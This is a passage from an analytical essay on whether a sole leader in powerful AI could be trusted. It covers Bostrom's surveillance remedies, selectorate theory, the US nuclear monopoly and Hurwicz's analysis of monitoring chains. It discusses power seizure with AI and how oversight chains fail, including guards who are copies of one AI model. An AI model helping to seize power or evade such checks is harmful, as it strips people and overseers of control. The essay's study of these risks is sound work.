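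To show how far preventive policing might go, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI monitor the officials to prevent abuse. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output.

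False alarms could be a bigger problem than money. Suppose the world contains eight billion people, of whom 8,000 are plotters, and the system wrongly accuses one innocent person in a thousand. It would accuse eight million innocent people, or about a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. To stay within even that ratio, the system could wrongly accuse no more than about one innocent person in ten thousand.

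Bostrom's remedies don't strictly require a world government. Under his hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose its own scheme on everyone else in an emergency, even if the scheme weren't fully legitimate. This is close to a sole AI leader, though Bostrom doesn't present it as a good outcome.

His paper does not recommend any of these remedies overall, and offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against. He warns that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, and that if a world government fell into the wrong hands, political progress might end for good. But he also argues that the need to prevent devastation is a reason in favour of such powers, and that this reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true.

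Bostrom says that a surveillance system would take years to build, whereas a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. One answer is to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would make oppression more likely, since a later government could find the system ready to use.

### Whether the enforcer would be worse than the danger

Critics of these remedies argue that a global enforcer could increase the risk of catastrophe. They set aside freedom and privacy and ask only whether the enforcer would make people safer.

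The first argument is that an enforcer can't prevent anything after it loses power, so staying in power has to come first. It would have reason to treat anyone planning a revolt as a danger to the world, even if the rebels had no interest in weapons. If 15 per cent of the world's people resisted constant surveillance and the enforcer killed them, it would have caused devastation by Bostrom's own definition. The enforcer might also suppress harmless inventions because they made somebody else rich enough to challenge it.

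One reply is that a government with extremely powerful AI would have no reason to kill dissenters, because they couldn't threaten it. This makes a massacre less likely, but it also means the government could ignore the dissenters completely. Another reply is that a properly designed enforcer would value power only as a means of protecting people, and would give it up if its power began to do more harm than good. The critics answer that nobody knows how to design such an institution, and that ambitious people would try to capture it.

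The critics also argue that the enforcer would have reason to keep the weapons it forbids. Bostrom himself suggests that a global institution might hold nuclear weapons in case somebody secretly rebuilt them, and his surveillance system relies on AI. The critics expect the enforcer to go further and search for new weapons to stay ahead. This argument is particularly strong against an AI leader, which has the forbidden technology from the start. The leader could defend every improvement to that technology, including those that would help with a coup, as necessary for stopping rivals.

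Their other main argument is that a government able to reduce a risk may not want to. Many governments could end wasteful farm subsidies but keep paying them because the farmers who benefit care much more about them than the taxpayers who each lose a little. Similarly, an AI leader might shut down its enemies' dangerous projects but allow a profitable customer's to continue. The public would then live under a powerful enforcer and still face much of the original danger.

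Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make the solution to some of these problems "trivial", since it could ban the destructive use of the technology. His defenders point out that a government can fail to adopt a trivial solution, so he hasn't claimed that it would act. They add that "effective" may already mean governance with the right aims. That reading makes his statement easier to defend, but it leaves open how anyone would create such a government.

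Bostrom's defenders also accuse the critics of exaggerating his position, since he analyses strong surveillance without endorsing it overall. The critics cite the summary of his paper, which says that a general ability to deal with easily available means of mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. The two claims are compatible, because Bostrom thinks such surveillance would be necessary in some possible worlds but doesn't say whether it would be worth its drawbacks. The critics' case against a global enforcer doesn't depend on whether he recommends one.

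The critics would rather have many people work quickly on protective inventions such as vaccines and better masks. The objection is that these protections must also reach people after they are invented. Faster research could produce the danger and the remedy in the same year, and disaster could still follow if the remedy isn't delivered in time.

The most promising reply is that strong enforcement could be temporary and narrow. If the danger is unusually high for a few decades, governments could closely police a few activities during that time and leave everything else alone. The critics answer that this works only if people have a reliable way to take these enforcement powers back.

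How long narrow enforcement would work depends on training costs. In the example where the cost starts at $1 billion and falls by two-thirds a year, suppose chip controls can detect any training run costing more than $10 million. They would work for a little over four years. If vaccines and other defences were ready by then, the controls could end without much harm. If not, the leader would have to choose between giving up and monitoring far more people.

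A leader's promise to stop is also more believable for chip controls than for surveillance. Chip controls weaken as training gets cheaper, unless somebody deliberately extends them. But surveillance of a population gets easier as cameras and AI improve, so the leader's power grows even if it does nothing.

### How much trust each method requires

How much trust a method requires depends on what it would let a bad leader do that the leader couldn't do otherwise. Withholding a model and guarding its weights require little extra trust, because they give the leader no new way to coerce anybody. The leader's sole possession of the AI is still dangerous, but the leader would have that AI even if its security were poor.

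Vetting users requires little trust in whoever does it when people who are refused can go elsewhere, as Hugging Face did. A sole leader could leave a whole country's hospitals undefended by refusing that country's applications, and might not have to explain why.

Chip controls and inspections require much more trust, since the leader could use them to hold back other countries' economies and learn their secrets. The affected governments would at least notice such abuse. They would see that their chips hadn't arrived, and they could complain if an inspector asked to see their military plans.

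Sabotage and mass surveillance require the most trust in the leader. The leader could use them in secret, and could also use them to disable armed forces and find opponents before they organise, which is much of what a coup needs. But they are also the methods that might still work once dangerous AI became cheap. The safest methods to allow would probably protect people for only months or a few years.

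The earlier formulas can show when stronger enforcement is worth its danger. In the example with twenty actors and a leader with a 2 per cent yearly risk, enforcement that removes half of the others' risk leaves a total risk of 10.9 per cent. If mass surveillance would instead remove 99 per cent of the others' risk, and all catastrophes are equally bad, it is worthwhile as long as the leader's own yearly risk rises to no more than about 10.7 per cent. But if misuse by the leader is ten times as bad as misuse by anyone else, the limit is about 2.9 per cent, less than one percentage point above the leader's original risk.

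## Whether self-interest would keep the leader from misuse

Premise 4a, that the leader will not itself commit catastrophic misuse, could be true even if the leader is selfish. Someone who already dominates the world has little to gain from killing people, and could perhaps make everyone comfortable while giving up almost nothing. If so, people could accept a sole leader without knowing whether it was good.

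### The case that the leader need not be good

The essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* sets out one version of this argument. Its author, who works on limiting AI proliferation, is thinking of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The argument has six premises:

1. Superintelligence will let people build cheap weapons that nobody can defend against.
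2. Deterrence can restrain a few holders of such weapons but not many, so somebody has to stop everyone else from getting them.
3. The American and Chinese governments will probably take over the first superintelligence projects and do this together.
4. AI will make the world so rich that excellent lives for everyone will cost a tiny share of what the rulers own.
5. Most people care at least slightly about others, so some of the rulers will pay.
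6. Selfish rulers won't be able to overthrow the generous ones, who could retaliate with the same weapons.

In a thought experiment about how bad extreme concentration of power would be, the author tentatively concludes that concentrated power is necessary and "probably ok". The author doesn't hope for such a future.

The second premise is plausible because the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rivals. Two rivals form one pair that could go to war, ten form 45, and a hundred form 4,950. If each pair had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of war each year, the chance of at least one war in a year would be 0.1 per cent with two rivals, 4.4 per cent with ten and about 99 per cent with a hundred. This is a strong reason to have few holders, but a much weaker reason to prefer one holder to two, because at that rate two would have only about a 5 per cent chance of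 war in fifty years.

Self-interest makes some misuse unlikely. A leader that owns the world's factories and data centres would lose a great deal in the kind of catastrophe wanted by the people Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual. But the leader might still kill many people to end a revolt or clear land it wanted. The leadership's self-interest also wouldn't restrain an engineer in the organisation who wanted a massacre.

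Self-interest is a much worse defence against a seizure of power, because selfish people often get what they want by seizing power. A company that took over its government would no longer have to fear taxes, prosecution or a forced break-up. The essay's third premise already comes close to such a seizure. If two governments took control of every AI project on Earth without other countries' consent, they would be committing catastrophic misuse even if they then made everyone rich.

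The last three premises therefore support a different claim, that life after the seizure would be good. Someone who accepts it could treat the leader's misuse as a lesser harm than a plague. But comfort may not make up for the loss of power. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel whenever he liked.

### What a slight concern for others would buy

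Giving each of the world's eight billion people $20,000 a year would cost $160 trillion, which is more than the world now produces in a year. That would be about a seventh of world output if AI raised output tenfold, and less than 0.2 per cent if AI raised it a thousandfold.

Whether a ruler would pay even 0.2 per cent depends on what else he wants. Suppose he divides his wealth between his own projects and the public. If doubling spending on his projects always pleases him 99 times as much as doubling spending on the public, his best choice is to give the public 1 per cent. In the thousandfold case, that would be over $100,000 per person each year. But if every extra dollar for his projects pleases him 99 times as much as an extra dollar for the public, he will give the public nothing, however rich he becomes.

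A tenth palace usually adds less for a ruler than the first, but a ruler might always find more to spend on outdoing a rival or settling other galaxies. The argument holds only if rulers' own wants become nearly satisfied and they also care about other people.

The argument also depends on the leader's other wants being harmless. A commenter on the essay objected that people also have an urge to dominate others, which is often much stronger than their altruism. The author conceded that the argument had given too little weight to rulers who want bad outcomes. Such a ruler could provide food and housing cheaply, but could also cheaply use an AI system to take them away from anyone who disobeyed.

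A ruler may also care about people in a way they would hate. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a written debate with the AI safety writer Seth Herd, a pseudonymous author called cousin_it suggests that even a well-meaning ruler could impose his ideology or religion on everyone, for example by putting gay people through conversion therapy. A ruler with no special fondness for humans could spend his spare wealth on new creatures he liked better.

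### Why the argument needs more than one ruler

The essay's sixth premise compares generous rulers to North Korea, which the United States could defeat in a war but doesn't attack because North Korea could do terrible damage first. This protection disappears with a sole leader. A generous leader wouldn't need it, since nobody would threaten its generosity, but if the leader is cruel, there is no generous ruler to resist it.

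Having several rulers wouldn't necessarily be better. Suppose each has a 70 per cent chance of being generous and a 5 per cent chance of being cruel. With five rulers, the chance that at least one is generous rises to 99.8 per cent, but the chance that at least one is cruel also rises, to 22.6 per cent. What happened to the public would then depend on which rulers could restrain the others.

Retaliation with weapons of mass destruction is a poor way to protect another ruler's subjects. A ruler who released a plague to punish a neighbour's cruelty would kill many of the people he wanted to help, so the neighbour might not believe the threat. The essay's critic makes a related point about North Korea, where nuclear weapons protect the government but citizens have no comparable threat to use against it.

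### Rulers who need no supporters

Most rulers provide for at least some of their people because they need those people. In their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed selectorate theory to predict who benefits. *Policy failure and political survival* explains the theory's two main terms: the selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

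Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. If he needs the support of only ten generals, he can give each $100 million, and no public hospital could please them as much. If he needs the support of ten million voters, he can give each only $100. A hospital system that costs $1 billion and is worth $500 to each voter would win him more support. The theory therefore predicts that leaders with small coalitions will favour private rewards and leaders with large ones will favour public goods.

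The selectorate's size affects loyalty. If any of a thousand officers could replace one of the ten generals, each general knows that a new ruler would probably leave him out, so he has good reason to stay loyal even if the current ruler pays him less.

Some evidence supports the theory. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared districts where the president needed coalitions of different sizes. Districts with smaller coalitions got more private goods, such as maize vouchers, while those with larger coalitions got better access to health care and more electricity in homes. *Selectorate theory in hybrid regimes* compared Hong Kong before and after its 1997 political change, with Singapore as the control, and also found that public goods increased with coalition size.

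Other evidence counts against a simple version of the theory. Gallagher and Hanson point out that narrow ruling groups in China, Vietnam and the fast-growing capitalist states of East Asia provided public goods to people they excluded from power. They think the preferences of both the ruling group and the excluded people matter, as well as the group's size. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* adds that it is hard to tell who belongs to the coalition in a country without meaningful formal rules for changing leaders. Arena and Nicoletti argue that the prediction about public goods depends on modelling choices that the theory's assumptions don't justify.

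These criticisms may offer an AI leader's subjects little reassurance. Excluded people in East Asia could still work, strike or rebel, which gave their rulers some reason to consider them. A leader whose AI had replaced soldiers, officials and workers might need nobody outside its small circle. It would then not need to build hospitals to stay in power, and what people received would depend on its preferences. Good intentions would therefore matter more in such a leader than in a king or president who needs his subjects.

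Cousin_it's main historical example is Leopold II, who was good to the Belgians he ruled while treating the Congolese horribly. The same man behaved differently towards people with different amounts of power. Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with superintelligent AI wouldn't need to exploit anyone. But the early United States had little need for Native Americans' labour and took their land anyway. Land on Earth would stay scarce even if AI made most goods abundant.

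People have also won political rights because they could threaten their rulers with force. The essay's critic argues that democracy spread because guns let a peasant kill a knight, and *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* describes a similar standard account linking democracy to military technology. The essay's author replies that China had gunpowder in the ninth century but remained a monarchy for another thousand years, and instead credits the industrial revolution with making workers valuable. An AI leader could escape both pressures, because it would need no human workers and would have robots to fight armed people.

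### Whether a secure ruler would behave better

Past rulers have always had enemies to fear, and a king who lost his throne could also lose his life and his family. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd blames much of rulers' cruelty on this fear and on competition for power. He thinks "secure power probably purifies". A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would be safe, would have no need to exploit anyone, and could get honest advice whenever he asked. Herd expects an ordinary person in this position to become better over decades or centuries.

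Herd also attributes many deaths under dictators to ignorance. For example, a Soviet official promised Khrushchev that his region would triple its meat production, and slaughtered so many animals to meet the target that production collapsed in later years. An honest AI adviser could have warned Khrushchev about the plan.

Herd estimates a 1 to 10 per cent chance that the person most likely to gain control would be truly horrible, though he is very uncertain. The estimate assumes that someone has already gained absolute power, so it is closer to the chance that a takeover would lead to horrible rule, and is not an estimate of leader risk. Herd would prefer that nobody build such AI until people understand it better, and defends concentrated power only as the least bad option if that fails.

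Some research on existing governments supports one part of his argument. *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons* argues that leaders who expect to be in power only briefly are unlikely to invest in public goods that take a long time to pay off. Security may therefore make a ruler more patient, but it can also lead the ruler to pursue a cruel plan for longer.

Critics doubt that a safe ruler would use his time to improve himself. One asks what would become of a three-year-old if an AI gave him everything he asked for and he never faced a difficulty he hadn't chosen. Another points out that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a secure ruler might control culture to stay admired. Cousin_it expects rulers to demand AI that agrees with them, and cites the American government's dispute with Anthropic. Herd answers that a ruler would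 have to ask a superintelligence to flatter him and would remember having asked. This might embarrass some rulers, but others would enjoy the flattery anyway.

The secure ruler Herd describes is also hard to reconcile with the weapons that make a sole leader seem necessary. If a small group can build a weapon that nobody can defend against, that group can threaten the leader too. The leader would be safe only if enforcement were almost perfect, and cheaper training would keep increasing the number of people who could pose a threat. The leader would be least secure at the beginning, while others could still stop it, and it would have to make its first decisions about surveillance and force then. Those decisions could be hard to reverse.

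### Whether power corrupts

Opponents of a single AI project sometimes compare it to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its wearer great power and corrupts even those who mean to do good with it. They argue that most people behave fairly well partly because they depend on others who can criticise them, refuse to help or leave. Power protects a ruler from these pressures, so nobody corrects his faults.

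Herd agrees that power and bad conduct have usually gone together, but he blames competition rather than power. History can't easily settle this disagreement, because powerful rulers have nearly always had enemies. The best test would be a ruler with enormous power and nobody to fear, and Herd says there has never been one.

His example of Russian nobles under serfdom gives his argument only limited support. He says the nobles exploited their serfs for money and rarely out of sadism, and that some of the worst treatment came from nobles facing financial ruin. But he also says the nobles could have improved the serfs' lives by giving up relatively little comfort. He says he learned everything he knows about the period by asking AI models.

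Even if power doesn't change anyone's character, it can still go to bad people. Suppose one person in a hundred enjoys hurting others, and such people are five times as likely as anyone else to reach the top. Almost 5 per cent of leaders would then enjoy hurting others. The prospect of sole leadership could strengthen this selection, since the people who most want absolute power would try hardest to get it. If Herd is right about competition, the contest would also make the winner worse before he could feel secure.

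### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical case is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August, killing well over 100,000 people. The American government saw the bombings as a way to end the war, and historians still disagree about whether they were justified. A leader that deliberately killed that many people with AI would be committing catastrophic misuse, even in wartime.

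The United States did not use the bomb again during the next four years, but it continued to build more and secretly tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. Holloway writes that an atomic air offensive became the central element of American strategy for a war with the Soviet Union. Some officials also hoped that the monopoly would help them in negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) reports that James Byrnes, the secretary of state, moved towards cooperation in late 1945 after finding that the bomb wasn't winning him concessions.

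Several influential people wanted to use the monopoly to keep the Soviet Union from getting a bomb. Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured force. In his book *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted international control. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a well-known pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war, hoping to prevent a far worse one later. His reasoning closely resembles the present argument for stopping AI proliferation by force.

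Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why no attack took place. The public was tired of war and wanted soldiers home. Many officials thought a surprise attack would violate American principles. Gentile similarly writes that the ideal of never striking first led leaders to advocate preventive war cryptically. Zaidi and Dafoe also estimate roughly that a war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens and left the Soviet army occupying much of Europe for at least a year.

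The United States might not have been able to destroy the Soviet programme anyway. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it lacked good information about its targets. Many officials saw no need to hurry. Planners assumed in one war plan that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car.

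Public support for preventive war grew little until after 1950, when the US nuclear monopoly had ended. This fits Herd's view that threatened rulers are more dangerous than secure ones. It also suggests that a leader could become most dangerous as its lead begins to shrink.

### Why the Soviet Union refused the American offer

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly. In March 1946, a group of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer completed a plan usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They thought inspectors alone couldn't prevent countries from building bombs, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all the world's uranium and run every dangerous facility itself. It would spread these facilities among countries so that none would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand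 over its own bombs and factories in stages.

The financier Bernard Baruch made the plan stricter before he presented it to the United Nations in June. He demanded guaranteed punishment for violators, and he wanted to stop Security Council members from using their vetoes to avoid it. His plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources but let the United States keep its bombs until the end. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both first.

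Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. The United States would have had to disarm before it knew whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

Each side had a reasonable objection to the other's plan. Inspectors with enough access to reassure the Americans would also have learned where to bomb Soviet facilities. The Soviet government also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any international authority. When the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted on its report in December, ten members supported Baruch's proposals and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

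Better terms might not have changed the result. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses his cables to show that he followed the negotiations closely and approved a proposal for international inspection, but this doesn't mean he wanted an agreement. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think the American government had also lost hope by the middle of 1946 and was negotiating only for propaganda.

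Supporters of a sole AI leader can point out that the United States seriously considered giving up its nuclear monopoly and never attacked the Soviet Union to preserve it. Opponents can reply that the terms the United States offered protected its advantage until the last stage. The history also suggests that a sole AI leader might be unable to prove its good intentions. A rival would have to accept inspections or stop its own work before the leader gave up anything important, and might refuse even if the leader was honest.

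### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 formally recognised as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, but kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy. In return, all members promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

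The treaty set no deadline for disarmament, and none of the five has given up its weapons. Italian diplomats criticised the treaty at the time as "the first unequal treaty of the twentieth century". The number of warheads has fallen from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, which is still enough to destroy many countries. A promise to give up power later is weak protection if those who made it can choose when to carry it out.

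Supporters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can fairly say it worked better than many people expected. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Stalin and Mao both controlled nuclear weapons before the treaty existed, and neither used them, although few people would call either man trustworthy. Self-interest therefore seems to have restrained even brutal rulers.

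But both men faced enemies who could retaliate. Their restraint therefore supports the assumption in the essay on offence-dominant weapons that a few rulers can deter one another, and gives little reason to trust a ruler whom nobody can deter. Before they had nuclear weapons, both men had already caused millions of deaths among their own people, who had little power to stop them.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

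The United States was never a sole leader in the sense that matters for AI. The Soviet army had 175 divisions after demobilisation, and American planners knew they couldn't defeat it easily. American presidents also had to win elections and needed soldiers to carry out their orders. Many of the constraints on the United States might not apply to an AI leader.

| What held the United States back | Whether it would restrain a sole AI leader |
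|---|---|
| Voters and soldiers who were tired of war | Only if the leader still needed voters or soldiers |
| A small number of bombs | Less, because a leader can copy its AI as often as its chips allow |
| Poor information about Soviet facilities | Less, if AI made hidden projects easier to find |
| The Soviet army's ability to occupy Europe | No, since by definition no rival could stop the leader |
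| Confidence that the monopoly would last | Yes, but only until the leader noticed a rival catching up |
| The belief that striking first was wrong | Only if the leader shared that belief |

An AI leader might also have less need to kill anyone. In 1948, stopping the Soviet bomb would have required a terrible war, but an AI leader might stop a rival project by corrupting its data. That would make mass death less likely, but the leader would also be more tempted to coerce rivals if it could do so without a war.

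Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing firm lessons from a single historical case, and they list other differences between nuclear technology and AI. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead in AI. AI also has far more uses in ordinary business, so other countries would lose much more if it were restricted. AI development is harder to detect than nuclear facilities and tests, so it would be harder to check whether an AI leader was keeping a promise to stop.

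They also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack. That limit gave nuclear powers a reason to accept smaller arsenals. AI has no obvious point beyond which more stops being useful, so a selfish leader might never decide it had enough.

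## Who guards the guardians

Self-interest gives little protection against a leader that wants more power. Premise 4a, that the leader will not itself commit catastrophic misuse, may therefore depend on somebody else preventing it. But anyone able to stop the leader would also be powerful, and people would have to watch them too.

This worry appears in the Roman poet Juvenal's sixth *Satire*, where friends advise a husband to lock up his wife and put guards on her. The speaker asks who will guard the guards, since a clever wife will start by winning them over. Roughly five hundred years earlier, Plato had taken the opposite view in the *Republic*. There, Socrates says that the guardians of an ideal city must never get drunk, and his companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

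In the Republic, Plato expected the right education to make guardians trustworthy. But in the same book, Glaucon tells a story about a ring that makes its owner invisible, and asks whether anyone would still behave justly if they could do wrong without consequences. A trustworthy leader would behave well even with such a ring.

Juvenal's question leads to the guardian regress, the problem that whoever watches a guardian needs watching too. If this were always true, enforcement would take an infinite number of guardians. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz argues that it isn't, because he observes that people follow many rules fairly well in everyday life. He describes several ways the chain of guardians can end.

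### Legal and illegal strategies

Hurwicz treats a set of rules as a game. The rules list the strategies that each player may legally choose and the outcome that should follow from each combination of choices. But players can also choose illegal strategies, which the rules forbid. He calls the game that includes both legal and illegal strategies the true game.

The economist Roger Myerson illustrates the difference with chess in *Fundamental theory of institutions* (2009). Either player could grab the other's king at any time. Most players don't, because cheating would ruin their reputation outside the game.

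For Hurwicz, enforcement succeeds when every illegal strategy is less attractive to a player than some legal one. He admits that this may be too demanding, since a normally law-abiding person might start cheating if everyone else did. Myerson therefore requires only that each player does best by obeying when all the others obey. In symbols, for every player and every illegal strategy *d*, there must be a legal strategy *c* such that:

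U(*c*, while others obey) > U(*d*, while others obey)

Here U is the value the player puts on the result. A law against seizing power defines the legal game, but it doesn't by itself change these values. The illegal strategy could still be better for a leader that commands a robot army.

Myerson's condition also allows many sets of rules to hold among the same people, depending on what they expect of one another. If officials began to expect that everybody would obey an AI company's board instead of the constitution, each official could find it safest to obey the board.

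### People who uphold rules from conviction

The regress can end with a person who doesn't need watching, whom Hurwicz calls an intervenor. Intervenors want others to follow the rules, and they have enough power, money or public respect to stop those who don't. Hurwicz thinks such people exist but are rare, and gives honest judges as an example.

Society's values affect how many intervenors there are. Nobody ever effectively enforced Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, and Hurwicz suggests this may be because the rule had too little support.

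An intervenor must have power over the wrongdoer as well as good intentions. A judge could order a sole leader to shut down a model, but somebody would have to carry out the order. If the head of the organisation were the intervenor, the regress would end, but only because the leader was trustworthy, and premise 4a would then be true without any outside check.

Honest employees are a more promising safeguard while the leader still needs employees. Suppose one employee in ten would expose a plot whatever the personal consequences, and the plotter can't tell which ones. A plot that needs fifty employees would have a 0.5 per cent chance of staying secret, while one that needs three would have a 73 per cent chance. Replacing staff with AI therefore makes a plot more likely to stay secret, even if the remaining people are as honest as before.

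With so few witnesses, the plotter can also easily guess who talked. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies an official who can retaliate against the one person able to report him. If investigators come only after a complaint, he can tell from their arrival that the witness complained. Investigators can protect witnesses by also visiting when nobody has complained. This would help against an AI leader only if the investigators could get into the building and act on what they found.

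### Voters as the last guardians

Hurwicz also imagines law-enforcement officers who take bribes and supervisors who do nothing about it. If the supervisors are elected, voters can vote them out, which gives the next supervisors a selfish reason to control their officers. Nobody needs to oversee the voters, because they have their own interest in good law enforcement.

Voters can hold officials accountable only if they know what officials have done, can vote freely, can remove them from office, and have somebody better to elect. Myerson (2021), in *Outlook for democracy and democratic institutions*, considers autonomous, elected local governments essential to civil society. Such governments let future national leaders earn a reputation that doesn't depend on the current ruler.

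A sole leader could undermine each of these conditions. If the leader is a company, voters can't dismiss its chief executive and can only elect a government that might restrain him. If the leader is a state project, voters can remove the politician in charge, but only if they learn about the misuse in time. They might not, since victims of some of the AI break-ins in 2026 noticed nothing until the developers told them.

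Elections also work better against repeated misconduct, such as taking bribes, than against a seizure of power, because a leader who has taken over the government can cancel the next election.

Most people whose safety depended on a sole AI leader would have no vote over it. An American leader, for example, would answer only to the roughly 4 per cent of the world's population who live in the United States.

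### Officials whose ambition rewards honesty

Ambitious people can end the regress without being especially honest. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting operation that led to arrests and prosecutions. These officials weren't elected, but the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame for the corruption.

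This worked because the officials were outside the chain of bribes and could arrest people in it. Success also brought them a reward that the people they arrested couldn't block. A prosecutor who exposed an AI company's plot today might become famous and run for governor.

If the company were about to control the government, the same ambitious prosecutor could gain more by helping the company than by prosecuting it. Ambition therefore supports honest enforcement while people expect the law to be enforced, but could quickly start to favour the leader once they expect that to fail.

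### Three guards in a circle

In Hurwicz's circle, the first guard watches a treasure, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. The first guard also watches the third, so no fourth guard is needed. This arrangement works only if each guard can see what the guard they watch is doing and can make that guard behave.

Guards may prefer to collude rather than report one another. Suppose an engineer would lose $1 million if an auditor reported him, and the auditor would earn a $50,000 bonus for the report. Any bribe between those two amounts leaves both better off, and the next guard may take a bribe as well. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, shows that monitoring becomes impossible if guards have no ethical motives, neighbouring guards can make such bargains, and rewards and punishments are limited.

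This result can fail if even one guard is incorruptible. If each of three guards has an independent 30 per cent chance of being incorruptible, the chance that at least one is incorruptible is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. But if the guards are three copies of a sole leader's AI model, they will probably all be incorruptible or all be corruptible, and the chance stays near 30 per cent.

In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) proposes a contract that holds the monitor accountable for monitoring. For example, a shop owner could secretly arrange fake thefts and pay a security guard for each one he reports. The guard would have a reason to keep looking even when nobody was watching him. But the owner has to control the guard's pay and must not be a thief himself. A sole AI leader could test its staff this way, but an outsider could test the leader only if the outsider had power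 over the leader's rewards.

The guards also need to understand a great deal because, as Myerson points out, a guard who judges another may also have to judge how well that guard judged somebody else. He suggests that powerful officials solve this by meeting as a group, where everyone hears the evidence against any member. If they allow an unfair punishment, they stop trusting one another and may all lose power.

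A sole leader could have a group inside its organisation whose members check one another, perhaps the chief executive, the board and the head of security. Each would need some power that the others couldn't take away. If the chief executive could dismiss the other two, they couldn't hold him in check. A rival outside the organisation couldn't act as a guard even if it saw everything, because by definition no rival can stop a sole leader.

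Hurwicz mentions physical devices that need no human guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Such devices work only if the driver can't remove them. An AI leader might build similar restraints into its systems, but it would probably have the skill and access to remove them.

### When a calculating leader would be deterred

Except for a leader that is itself honest, these ways out depend on the leader expecting someone to stop it. Suppose successful misuse would gain the leader G compared with behaving well, failure would cost it S, and the chance that somebody stops it is d. The average result of trying is (1 − d)G − dS. A leader that cares only about this average has no reason to try when the result is negative, which means:

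d > G / (G + S)

If G is 100, the chance of stopping the leader has to be above the following level:

| Cost of failure to the leader (S) | Chance of stopping it that deters it |
|---|---|
| 900 | Above 10% |
| 100 | Above 50% |
| 50 | Above 67% |
| 5 | Above 95% |
| 0 | Certainty |

In the last case, the leader has nothing to lose by trying, so even a tiny chance of success makes misuse worthwhile.

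Myerson restates a similar rule from the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler. An official will stay honest only if the rewards he would lose if caught are at least as large as his gain from abuse divided by the chance of discovery. An official who could steal $10,000 with a one-in-ten chance of discovery must have at least $100,000 to lose. Myerson therefore expects political institutions to need well-paid elites. A sole leader might gain control of a whole country, so it would need an enormous fortune to lose, and somebody would have to be strong enough to confiscate that fortune.

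The rule also depends on what the leader believes. If the actual chance of stopping the leader is 80 per cent but an overconfident chief executive thinks it is 40 per cent, a loss of 50 won't deter him. A leader that believes the world will end unless it takes control will assign G an enormous value, and hardly any realistic threat would deter it.

Deterrence doesn't always require proof of wrongdoing, however. Myerson describes a ruler who can't see whether a distant governor is corrupt but can see crises in the province, which happen more often under a corrupt governor. The ruler can reduce the governor's promised rewards after each crisis by:

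extra yearly benefit from corruption ÷ extra crises per year that it causes

An overseer could apply this to AI break-ins, where it is hard to tell an accident from an attack. Suppose a company saves $200 million a year through careless security, and this raises the number of break-ins by its agents from one a year to three. A fine of more than $100 million per break-in would remove the benefit, even if nobody could prove which incidents were the company's fault. Myerson's ruler also pays governors extra for crises that happen however well they behave.

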